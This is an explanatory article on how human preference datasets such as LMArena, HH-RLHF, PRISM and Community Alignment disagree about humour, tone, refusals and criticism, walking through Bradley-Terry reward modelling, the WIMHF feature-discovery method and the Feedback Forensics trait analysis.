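# Disagreement between human preference datasets about humour, tone, criticism and other response features

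## What preference datasets are and how they differ

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a record of which response a person, called the annotator, preferred. Annotators may be paid workers, chatbot users or people voting on a forum. Companies and researchers use these datasets to train and rank chatbots. Studies published since 2025 report that a joke or an informal tone can make annotators more likely to choose a response in one dataset and less likely in another.

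Suppose someone asks what to do about a neighbour's rooster that crows at four every morning. One response suggests inviting the neighbour to dinner and serving chicken. The other suggests talking to the neighbour, looking up the local noise rules and wearing earplugs in the meantime. A forum reader may well upvote the joke, but a paid annotator told to choose the more helpful response will probably choose the practical advice.

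Voters on Reddit, a large discussion forum, and paid data labellers can prefer different responses without either group being mistaken, because they are doing different tasks. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) contains a prompt for a language model to guess which of two Reddit answers got more upvotes. The prompt includes a reminder that people upvote what is helpful and relevant, but also what they find interesting or entertaining. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gave paid workers labelling data for the AI company Anthropic the narrower job of choosing the more helpful and honest response.

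### From a choice to a training signal

A single entry in a preference dataset is a preference pair: a prompt, a response A, a response B and a label for the winner. To get from many such labels to a better chatbot, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise contests into scores. Each response gets a number, its reward $r$, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

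$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. If A leads by one point, it has a 73% chance of winning, and if it leads by two, 88%. Adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between the rewards. The formula can also be used to estimate that difference from annotators' choices. If 70 out of 100 annotators pick the rooster joke, the lead that best fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85.

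A reward model is a language model that developers train to output such a number for any prompt and response. During training they minimise $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, summed over all the pairs. The penalty for a pair is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the rejected one two points higher. After training, the reward model can score responses that no annotator has compared. Bai and colleagues checked how well their reward model's scores could be read as probabilities. The model's accuracy followed the sigmoid curve closely when it was trained on helpfulness data alone, but it was slightly under-confident when trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

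In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tried DPO and three other methods on the same data.

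Either way, the chatbot learns whatever tends to separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones, including things the annotators never thought about. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, note that a model can learn a feature that didn't cause anyone's choice, as long as it correlates with the choices. The usual reward model also has no input for who was choosing or what instructions they were given. It takes only the rooster question and the joke, and outputs one number.

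Leaderboards use the same formula to score whole chatbots instead of individual responses. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits one Bradley-Terry coefficient to each chatbot and ranks the chatbots by it. If the voters on such a site like jokes, a chatbot that jokes will rise in the rankings.

### Eight datasets

The studies of disagreement rely on a fairly small number of datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduces one built specifically to capture differences between people. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses another, MultiPref, in which several annotators label the same pairs. The table gives the year of each dataset's paper and, for LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, the size.

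| Dataset | Prompts and responses | Who chose, and on what instructions |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena (2024); about 240,000 votes by January 2024 | Visitors to a public website write the prompts; two anonymous chatbots answer | The same visitor votes, without a rubric |
| HH-RLHF (2022); 169,352 comparisons | Crowdworkers write the prompts in live chats; Anthropic's models answer, mostly at 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworker picks the more helpful and honest response or, in a separate task, the more harmful one |
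| PRISM (2024); 68,371 rated responses in 8,011 conversations | Participants write the prompts; up to four of 21 chatbots answer, under orders to stay within 50 words | The same participant rates each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without guidelines on what makes a response good |
| Community Alignment (2025); 233,319 comparisons | Researchers supply some opening prompts and annotators write the others; a model gives four responses, with a prompt asking for diverse values | Paid annotators in five countries pick one response out of four |
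| Stanford Human Preferences (2022) | Reddit users write the posts; other Reddit users write the comments that serve as responses | Readers of the forum upvote what they like |
| MultiPref (2025) | Pairs of chatbot responses | Two experts, two non-experts and the language model GPT-4-Turbo label the pairs |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2025) | Many pairs set a response that fulfils a harmful request against one that refuses | In the version that Movva and colleagues use, one label per pair merges several attributes |
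| Tulu 3 mixture (2025) | Responses from the model in training, mixed with responses from other sources | One response in each pair counts as the chosen one |

Unlike the other datasets, Reddit contains comments that people wrote for other people, rather than chatbot responses. Nobody compared the comments two at a time; researchers make the pairs afterwards from the vote totals. Movva and colleagues keep a pair only if the winning comment has at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. "Preferred" therefore means something like "more popular with the people who read that thread". Most of those people did not have the problem in the post, so they probably find jokes about it funnier than the person who posted it does. In LMArena, HH-RLHF and PRISM, the person who chooses is also the person who asked.

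LMArena is the closest to Reddit in how little it requires of voters. Chiang and colleagues explain that they could not hold a large and varied public to one grading standard, so they ask only which response is better, and offer "tie" and "both are bad" for visitors who cannot decide. Visitors learn the names of the two chatbots only after voting. By January 2024, some 90,000 people had voted, and 77% of the conversations were in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above three million votes and describes how the university project became a separate site called LMArena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the platform selects which chatbots to pair, and its operators change the sampling weights as they add and retire models. As a result, the responses people compared in 2023 were quite different from those they compared in 2025.

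HH-RLHF is really two collections. In one, with about 118,000 comparisons, crowdworkers asked Anthropic's models for help and picked the better response. In the other, with about 44,000, they tried to provoke the models into harmful output and picked the *more* harmful response, which then counts as the worse one. Bai and colleagues let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, beyond telling them that lying isn't helpful. The workers did not always catch the lies: they often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work. The pool was small, too. At an early stage roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. (Sizes in the literature differ. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons and Chiang and colleagues 338,704 conversations, which is exactly twice as many, so presumably the larger figure counts both sides of each pair.)

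To reach a wider group, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the survey platform Prolific in late 2023. They asked each participant to have six conversations: two on any topic, two on something related to the participant's values, and two on something controversial where the participant lived. Participants rated the responses on a slider, which, unlike a vote, records how much better one response is than another. To turn these ratings into pairs, Movva and colleagues matched each turn's highest-rated response with its lowest-rated one and treated everything in between as a tie.

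Kirk and colleagues imposed the 50-word limit in PRISM so that length would not sway the ratings and participants would not tire. But 50 words leave little room for headings, bullet points or a humorous digression. Chiang and colleagues found that responses average 269 tokens (words or pieces of words) in LMArena and 79 in HH-RLHF, so a "long, structured answer" cannot mean the same thing in all three datasets.

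Community Alignment is the largest dataset built to study varied preferences. Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, at $28 to $90 an hour. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single prompt.

### Prompts, responses and labels

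With so many differences at once, it helps to have a way of sorting them. Movva and colleagues write the process that generates a preference dataset as a product of three probability distributions, where $p$ is the prompt, $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the responses and $y$ is the label:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p) \cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p) \cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

From left to right, the factors in the formula describe how somebody writes a prompt, models or people produce two responses, and an annotator chooses between them. The prompt distribution describes what people ask about. PRISM, for example, includes many contested moral questions by design. The response distribution depends on which models or people answered and how the researchers sampled their answers. The label distribution depends on the annotators and their instructions. The formula has no separate symbols for these, so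 two datasets can differ in the last factor because different people chose or because similar people had different instructions.

PRISM and Community Alignment show how much the way responses are sampled can matter. PRISM's opening responses come from different chatbots answering independently. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write three responses together that reflected diverse values, then added a default response from a Llama model as the fourth. Movva and colleagues find that the responses in PRISM differ mainly in tone, style and whether the chatbot engages with the question at all, while those in Community Alignment differ in content, such as whether the advice mentions the environment. They attribute this to the sampling, because annotators for both datasets were told to start conversations guided by their values. But the prompts differ too, since values-guided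 conversations were only one of the three types that Kirk and colleagues requested for PRISM, and some of the prompts in Community Alignment came from the researchers. The sampling explanation is still plausible, because asking one model for a spread of values should produce this sort of variety in content.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

A dataset can reveal a preference about a feature only if that feature varies between the paired responses. Movva and colleagues call such a feature a measurable preference. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that addresses their faith, and others would like a secular one about healing taking time. If both responses are secular, the annotator will still pick one, but the choice won't show whether they would have preferred a reply that addresses faith.

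Zhang and colleagues found that the models they tested could write responses that leaned towards traditional values, but seldom did so by default. They first sampled four responses to each everyday prompt from a model in the usual way, independently and with some randomness. On average across models, only 15% of these sets of four contained even one such response. When the researchers instead prompted a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

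An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which response the annotators chose. In LMArena, for example, Movva and colleagues find that headings, lists and bold type raise a response's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points, with length held constant. This is a correlation, so voters may like the formatting itself or something else about the responses that have it.

A dataset can show that annotators are indifferent to a feature only if enough of its response pairs differ in that feature. In Community Alignment, 14% of pairs differ in whether a response recommends minimalist, budget-friendly traditional choices, and the estimated effect on annotators' choices is zero, which suggests that, on average, they did not care. If a dataset contains hardly any jokes, however, we can't learn anything about its annotators' sense of humour from the absence of a preference about humour.

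### What counts as disagreement

The word "disagreement" does duty for several different things in this literature, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Annotators can disagree about the same pair of responses. Bai and colleagues agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness and some from taste, and we can't tell which from a single label. MultiPref makes such disagreement easy to study because several annotators label the same pairs.

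Groups of annotators can also differ in how much weight they give a feature. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues find that the weight given to cultural or spiritual reflections varies with annotators' politics, and the weight given to prose over lists varies with their age, gender and education. Their test detects these differences but does not show whether two groups want opposite things or one only feels more strongly than the other.

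Two datasets conflict over a feature if annotators generally prefer it in one and disprefer it in the other. A difference only in the strength of the preference is not a conflict. Annotators within a dataset can also disagree without the dataset conflicting with another. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in Community Alignment prefer paragraphs to lists, although the dataset as a whole leans heavily towards lists. A second dataset that also favoured lists would not conflict with it, however much the annotators within each disagreed. Conversely, if every forum voter liked humorous responses and every crowdworker disliked them, the two datasets would conflict even though the annotators within each agreed.

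Movva and colleagues report that flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and less likely to be preferred in HH-RLHF. The jokes came from different sources, however. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF judged jokes written by a 2022 language model, while Reddit users judged jokes written by people trying to be funny, so the finding doesn't establish that the two groups differ in their taste for humour.

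## Features discovered from the data and compared across five datasets

Movva and colleagues found the conflict over jokes with a method they call WIMHF, after the initials of their paper's title. WIMHF finds the ways in which the paired responses in a dataset tend to differ, uses a language model to describe each difference, and then uses a regression to test which differences predict the annotators' choices. It can therefore discover features that researchers didn't already suspect. Studies of annotators' preferences usually can't, because they test only a list of features chosen in advance, such as politeness or humour.

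Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets: LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. They first removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness may decide those choices and the method is unlikely to detect it. They also removed everything that wasn't in English, which left roughly a third of the comparisons in Community Alignment.

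### From a pair of responses to a list of features

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. WIMHF uses an OpenAI model that turns each response into 1,536 numbers, and subtracts one response's embedding from the other's:

$$e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$$

If response A is the joke about the neighbour's rooster and response B is the practical advice, what they share (both are about a rooster) largely cancels out. The remainder reflects how they differ, but nobody can tell what the difference is by looking at 1,536 numbers.

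A sparse autoencoder makes the difference readable. This is a small network that rewrites a vector as a few active features out of a larger set. In WIMHF the set has 32 features, and about four of them are active for any one pair:

$$e_\Delta \approx \sum_{j=1}^{32} z_j \, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a fixed list of 1,536 numbers for feature $j$, and $z_j$ is the amount of that feature in this pair. Training adjusts the network so that these sums reproduce the original differences as closely as possible. To keep most of the $z_j$ at zero, the network retains only the $4B$ largest values in each batch of $B$ pairs, so one pair may have seven active features and another may have one.

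Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive values. When Movva and colleagues tried that, they got duplicate features, one for a concept's presence in response A and another for its presence in response B, so they allowed negative values too. A positive $z_j$ means that A shows the feature more, a negative $z_j$ means that B does, and zero means that the responses don't differ in it. For the rooster pair, a joke feature would be positive, or negative if the responses were swapped.

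A set of 32 features is very small compared with the tens of thousands that researchers need when they use sparse autoencoders to study the inside of language models. Movva and colleagues tried sizes from 16 to 128 and found that larger sets were more repetitive and predicted the annotators' choices no better. However, with 128 features, Community Alignment yielded 72 distinct features with usable descriptions, compared with 24 when the set had 32. The published lists are summaries at one level of detail, and a larger set might well split "informal language" into several features that annotators feel differently about.

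The features have no descriptions at this stage. To describe one, Movva and colleagues take five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values and ask GPT-5 what distinguishes the two responses in each pair. They repeat this with different pairs until they have five candidate descriptions. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then reads 300 other pairs in which the feature is active and marks which response fits each description better. The correlation between these marks and $z_j$ is the description's fidelity. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation could be due to chance.

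Across the seven datasets this leaves 160 features out of 224, from 16 in PKU-SafeRLHF to 31 in Community Alignment.

The descriptions fit only loosely, with an average fidelity of 0.33 across all the datasets. A phrase such as "responds with a joke" only roughly describes what a feature measures, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading actual pairs before trusting it. The sparse autoencoder still produced about four times as many usable features as principal component analysis, a standard alternative. Movva and colleagues also repeated the procedure on HH-RLHF with another embedding model and another random seed, and most of the features they examined had a close counterpart in the second run.

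### From a feature to a change in win rate

For each feature separately, a logistic regression estimates how well it predicts the choice:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, except that the difference in reward now depends on one feature and on length. Movva and colleagues want to estimate $\beta_j$, the feature's coefficient. The term $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, and $\gamma$ measures how much annotators favour longer responses. Without the length term, many of the results would be features that mostly track length. The intercept $\alpha$ should be close to zero because they shuffle which response comes first.

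In Community Alignment, the feature "presents information in narrative prose, not as an itemized list" has a coefficient of −0.37 per standard deviation, averaged over annotators. One standard deviation more of this feature in response A multiplies A's odds of winning by $e^{-0.37}$, or 0.69. (The paper says "log-odds" here, but it should say "odds".) If the two responses are otherwise evenly matched, A's chance of winning falls from 50% to 41%.

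That understates the effect in a typical pair where one response uses prose and the other a list. The feature is active in only 16% of pairs and zero in the rest, so its active values have a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{0.16}$, or 2.5 standard deviations. Multiplying −0.37 by 2.5 gives −0.93, so the prose response should win with probability $\sigma(-0.93)$, or about 28%.

Movva and colleagues express such effects as a change in win rate, but they describe this measure in two ways. They first call it the mean change when a response contains the feature, which seems to mean a comparison with a 50% win rate. Their formal definition compares A's win rate in pairs where A shows the feature more with its win rate in pairs where B does, and leaves out all other pairs. For the prose feature, the drop is 22 points (from 50% to 28%) on the first reading and 44 points (from 72% to 28%) on the second.

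The published numbers show which reading is right. For ten Community Alignment features the paper gives both a coefficient and a change in win rate, so the calculation above can serve as a test. These are the five with the largest coefficients:

| Feature in Community Alignment | Coefficient | Share of pairs | Change calculated on the second reading | Change reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, practical suggestions without ethical or systemic critique | 0.39 | 24% | +38 | +36 |
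| Narrative prose, not lists | −0.37 | 16% | −43 | −48 |
| Sustainability and eco-friendly options | −0.28 | 13% | −37 | −34 |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 27% | −25 | −25 |
| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 10% | −38 | −35 |

The other five agree to within two points. Every calculated figure would be half as large on the first reading, so the reported changes must compare the case where one response has the feature with the case where the other response has it.

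The main figures make the effects look larger than they are. On LMArena, refusing a request changes the win rate by −31 percentage points. This is the gap between winning and losing: a refusal beats a response of the same length that doesn't refuse about 34.5% of the time and loses 65.5% of the time. Subtracting 31 from 50 would wrongly give refusals a win rate of 19%.

### How much of the choice the features explain

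To measure how well the features predict choices, Movva and colleagues put all of a dataset's features into one regression and compare it with a reward model, which reads the full text. They score both by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives response A a higher chance of winning in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in one that B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

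The features average 0.672 and the reward model, built on Llama-3.2-3B, averages 0.766. A larger reward model with eight billion parameters hardly did better.

| Dataset | WIMHF features | Full response embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
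| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

The 93% for LMArena means that the features predict votes almost as well as the reward model does, not that they explain 93% of the votes. The reward model is itself a mediocre predictor there. Reddit's votes are the easiest to predict, perhaps because the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner.

HH-RLHF is the worrying case because its reward model predicts choices well but the features predict them badly, so most of what decides those choices is missing from the list. More than half of the shortfall is already present in the embeddings, before the sparse autoencoder is applied. This is probably partly because WIMHF looks only at responses and ignores prompts. Step-by-step instructions are a good response to a question about baking but not to one about burglary, and HH-RLHF contains many questions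 of both kinds. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine prompt and response, the AUC of the embeddings on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, although the average gain across datasets was below 0.01. The dispreference for jokes in HH-RLHF may be real, but it belongs to a set of features that accounts for a small part of what the crowdworkers were responding to.

*Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which presents an earlier form of the method, reports that across six datasets, five to ten concepts per dataset account for much of what embeddings can predict about the choices.

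Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, so Movva and colleagues could check the features against those reasons. One annotator picked a cycling itinerary because the list format made the route easier to follow, and the most active feature for that response was lists rather than prose. The researchers had GPT-5 compare 5,000 explanations with the four features active in each pair. At least one feature matched in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. However, they told GPT-5 to ignore direction, so an annotator who praised a list would also match a feature about avoiding lists. The test therefore supports the claim that the features are about things annotators notice, but it can't confirm that the signs are right.

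They also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model reads individual pairs of responses and proposes principles that might explain people's choices. They took the top ten features from each method on each of five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. The two methods tied on PKU-SafeRLHF, with eight significant features each. On LMArena, Inverse Constitutional AI did not find that voters disfavoured refusals and favoured formatting. It also produced broader statements, such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity", on which datasets seem unlikely to disagree.

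### Preferences within single datasets

Of the 160 features with usable descriptions, 98 significantly predict choices. The proportion ranges from 29 of 31 in Community Alignment to 7 of 22 in LMArena, though Community Alignment is the largest dataset, which makes small effects easier to detect. The table lists selected features that are relevant to disagreement between the datasets.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
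|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31% | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34% | 27% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10% | 15% |
| Reddit | Informal or slang language | +7% | 10% |
| Reddit | Joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance | +3% | 11% |
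| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9% | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral, non-profane tone | +14% | 11% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Serious, straightforward tone without humour | −12% | 12% |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that omits social and systemic critique | +12% | 10% |

The datasets disagree most clearly about refusals. On LMArena, refusals have the largest effect of any feature, and voters there prefer responses without them. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs in which the feature was strongest and found mostly requests for sexual or grotesque stories, where one chatbot wrote the story and the other refused with an apology. In those extreme cases, voters almost always chose the story. A separate feature, the absence of sexual roleplay or description, lowers the win rate by 14%. This effect persisted when the researchers removed every pair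 that contained an explicit refusal, so annoyance at being refused does not fully explain the voters' choices.

(A third LMArena feature, "produces explicit or erotic content instead of refusing", has a change of just +1%. Going by the captions alone, one would expect something much larger. Either the captions are too loose or the requests behind the two features are different.)

In HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, the response that complies with a harmful request tends to lose. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers who asked for harmful output were testing the model, so a response that complied counted as the worse one, whereas a visitor to LMArena who asks for a lurid story wants the story. The requests also differ, since the HH-RLHF feature concerns violence and crime. The contrast therefore doesn't show that crowdworkers and website visitors have different morals.

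Tone is less clear-cut. Reddit users prefer informal language, while annotators in PRISM and HH-RLHF prefer a neutral tone. But PRISM also has a feature described as "avoids personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone", with a change of −8%, almost the reverse of the +9% for a neutral, formal tone. Movva and colleagues interpret the PRISM results as a preference for balance, because participants disliked responses that asserted definite opinions (−8%) and disliked refusals to express any opinion on controversial topics even more (−14%). This seems reasonable, and it means that "neutral" can describe both a response that sets out both sides of the abortion debate and a refusal to discuss it.

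The figure for jokes on Reddit is especially uncertain. Only 12 of Reddit's 25 features are statistically significant, and 13 have a change in win rate of five points or more in either direction, so a change of three points is almost certainly not significant. Reddit also has a feature for "a curt, dismissive quip with no practical advice", and its change is −3%. Judging by the features discovered in the Reddit data, forum voters mildly like slang, but it isn't established that they like jokes.

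In the Tulu mixture, serious responses without humour do worse by 12 points. Responses without imaginative storytelling lose by the same margin, which suggests that many of the prompts asked for something playful, so the result may reflect the prompts as much as a general taste for comedy. Community Alignment is easier to interpret. Its annotators favoured optimism over critique, and they had a much stronger preference (+36%) for direct practical suggestions over responses that turned the question into an ethical or systemic one. People who ask for practical help probably don't want to hear about wider problems first.

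Some of the largest changes are also the hardest to interpret. On Reddit, "concise, direct advice" without extra elaboration has a change of +31%, and "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" has +29%. These can't both be simply preferences about length, and the regression is supposed to have controlled for length anyway. But when a feature is closely correlated with word count, its effect at a constant word count is its effect in unusual pairs, such as a long-winded comment that is no longer than its rival. Differences between two datasets on such features would be weak evidence of conflict.

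### The same twelve features in five datasets

So far each dataset has had its own features, and "a neutral, non-profane tone" in HH-RLHF isn't the same measurement as "informal or slang language" on Reddit. To compare the datasets on the same features, Movva and colleagues chose twelve and had an LLM judge, GPT-5 mini, look for all of them in LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and Reddit. For 10,000 random pairs per dataset, the judge marked whether response A or response B showed each feature more, or neither did. How well it recognises jokes is a separate question. The calculation is otherwise the same as before, with the judge's mark in place of $z_j$.

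For each feature, they left out any dataset in which fewer than 5% of pairs differed in it, because such a dataset could reveal little about preferences for that feature. Even at 5%, an estimate rests on only about 500 pairs, so sampling error alone would give it a margin of roughly nine points on either side, too wide to detect an effect the size of Reddit's +3% for jokes.

Their discussion gives these directions for the features on which datasets conflict:

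| Feature | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant joke instead of substantive advice | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Informal, expressive tone (jokes, exclamations, emojis) | Reddit, LMArena | HH-RLHF, PRISM |
| Critical stance that emphasises harms and negative consequences | Reddit | Community Alignment |

**Jokes.** This feature combines making a joke with leaving out substantive advice. Crowdworkers instructed to pick the more helpful response may object to the missing advice rather than the joke. A response that made the rooster joke and then explained the local noise rules would be a better test of humour. The effect in the Reddit dataset's own list is also small and probably insignificant, which is another reason to be careful.

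The evidence of disagreement is firmer for **informal tone**. LMArena voters strongly prefer it, while in PRISM it is the most dispreferred of the features tested. The slang feature learned from Reddit and the formality feature learned from PRISM fit the same pattern, and they came from separate autoencoders with no judge deciding what to look for. Since the definition of informal tone includes jokes, the first two rows of the table overlap and shouldn't count as two independent conflicts. PRISM's contested topics may also contribute to the difference, since people rarely welcome emojis in those conversations.

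**Critical stance.** Movva and colleagues call this feature anti-sycophantic, meaning that the response doesn't flatter the person asking. Reddit voters prefer critical responses and Community Alignment annotators don't, which is consistent with the +12% for optimism in Community Alignment's own list. But criticism can have different targets. A forum comment might warn a poster that their plan is a bad idea. In Community Alignment, where the researchers had asked a model for responses with diverse values, a critical response may bring up social problems nobody asked about.

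Hedging, personal opinion and emotional support were also among the twelve. The paper doesn't discuss their directions in each dataset, but the separately discovered features give some indication. For hedging, these features show little sign of conflict between datasets. Expressing uncertainty instead of answering has a change of −14% in HH-RLHF and −10% in PRISM, cautious and noncommittal framing has −21% in LMArena, and a definitive answer has +8% in Reddit. Saying that the answer depends on the person's circumstances, a milder form of hedging, makes almost no difference in Community Alignment (+1%).

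Results on personal opinion are mixed, as PRISM has already shown, but they don't amount to a conflict. LMArena's nearest feature, a statement that the chatbot is an AI without experiences or opinions, has a change of only −3%. HH-RLHF has a slight preference, also three points, for opinions and experiences over guidance and resources.

The datasets appear to differ on emotional support. On Reddit, anecdotes and encouragement in place of concrete guidance have a change of +10%, and in PRISM, generic emotional support in place of actionable advice has a change of +7%. In Community Alignment, a focus on emotions and mental well-being has a change of −5%, and actionable steps beat abstract advice about mindset by 17 points. If these features measure roughly the same thing, PRISM matches Reddit rather than Community Alignment. That would be an exception to the general pattern Movva and colleagues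 report, in which Reddit and LMArena form one group and HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment form another.

Movva and colleagues find that direct, on-topic answers and structured formatting consistently predict preference across the datasets. In Community Alignment, answering directly gains 36 points and using prose instead of lists loses 48. The results for individual datasets include some exceptions on formatting, though. "No lists or multiple options" has a change of +6% on LMArena, where voters otherwise favour headings and lists, and a single answer without lists has +5% in PRISM. The agreement on directness seems stronger, perhaps because people want their question answered whatever the task.

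We can't estimate how common conflict is among all features from the chart of twelve. Movva and colleagues picked features that seemed interesting and general enough to occur in several datasets, and a feature that is preferred in one dataset but dispreferred in another is more interesting than one that isn't. They also say that most of the preferences they discovered are specific to one dataset, such as how a response handles a question about abortion in PRISM, so those features can't be compared across datasets.

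All of these effects are also correlations. Each regression contains only one feature and length, so a feature's estimated effect can include the effect of anything that tends to accompany it. For example, informal responses on LMArena may come disproportionately from chatbots that voters like for other reasons, and the regression can't separate those reasons from informality.

The twelve-feature comparison leaves out PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu mixture, whose own feature lists disagree on refusals. The change in win rate for complying with a bad request is −34% in PKU-SafeRLHF and +10% in Tulu. This may be the sharpest conflict in the data, but the chart doesn't show it, because both datasets are missing and refusal itself isn't one of the twelve features.

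## Traits chosen in advance and compared across datasets

Unlike WIMHF, Feedback Forensics, which Findeis and colleagues released in September 2025 and have since revised, starts with features the researchers chose in advance. They had an LLM judge look for 40 traits in MultiPref, LMArena and PRISM, then compared the judge's answers with people's choices. They found that preferences in the three datasets are broadly similar, with some exceptions, which is a much milder conclusion than Movva and colleagues reached. The two conclusions differ partly because of the data, but a good deal of the difference comes from how the two papers report their numbers.

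### Forty traits and one judge

The traits cover format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety, and reasoning. Each is a short phrase, such as "is more polite" or "ends with a follow-up question". Findeis and colleagues gathered them from online discussions, earlier automated searches of preference data and research on how chatbots behave. They looked for traits that several sources mentioned, had worked well in their own experiments and seemed informative, although some meet only two of these conditions.

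The list includes factual correctness and following the requested format, and it would be odd if any dataset preferred responses without them. Including traits like these makes datasets look more alike. The twelve features that Movva and colleagues compared probably exaggerate the differences between datasets, because the researchers chose them partly for being interesting.

The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. It reads two responses and, for each trait, names response A, response B, both, or neither if the trait doesn't apply. It doesn't see which response people chose. The wording and the judge are the same for every dataset, so a politeness result in PRISM can be compared with one in MultiPref.

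The LMArena data are 10,000 English conversations from June to August 2024, and the PRISM data come from about 8,000 conversations. For MultiPref, the researchers pool expert and non-expert votes on 10,000 pairs of responses. MultiPref combines new responses with prompts from older collections, including LMArena and HH-RLHF, so its annotators judge answers to other people's questions.

### How strength works

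Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. Here one set is people's choices and the other is the judge's marks for a trait:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the share of pairs in which people chose the response with more of the trait, leaving out ties and pairs where the trait doesn't apply. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 0.5, because the judge sees each pair in random order. The formula then reduces to $\kappa = 2p_o - 1$.

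(Kappa usually involves estimating $p_e$ from the labels, but that would go wrong here. In MultiPref's stored order, 77% of the labels pick the second response, and the usual estimate would treat this as a bias that the judge could share. Findeis and colleagues calculate that it would shrink the dispreference for conciseness from −0.29 to −0.06.)

Strength is kappa multiplied by relevance, the share of all pairs to which the trait applies:

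$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

On LMArena, the trait "is more offensive" applies to only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. Its kappa is 0.74, which means the more offensive response wins 87% of those pairs. Because the trait applies to so few pairs, its strength is only 0.74 × 0.007, or about 0.005.

"Has more structured formatting" applies to 7,082 pairs and has a strength of 0.17. Dividing the strength by the relevance gives a kappa of 0.24, so the more structured response wins about 62% of the time. Voters prefer structured formatting far less consistently than they prefer offensive responses, but the strength for formatting is more than thirty times as large.

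Strength can also be measured as wins minus losses, divided by the total number of pairs. In 10,000 pairs, the more structured response wins about 4,400 times and loses about 2,700 times, a lead of about 1,700. For offensiveness, the lead is 61 minus 9, or 52.

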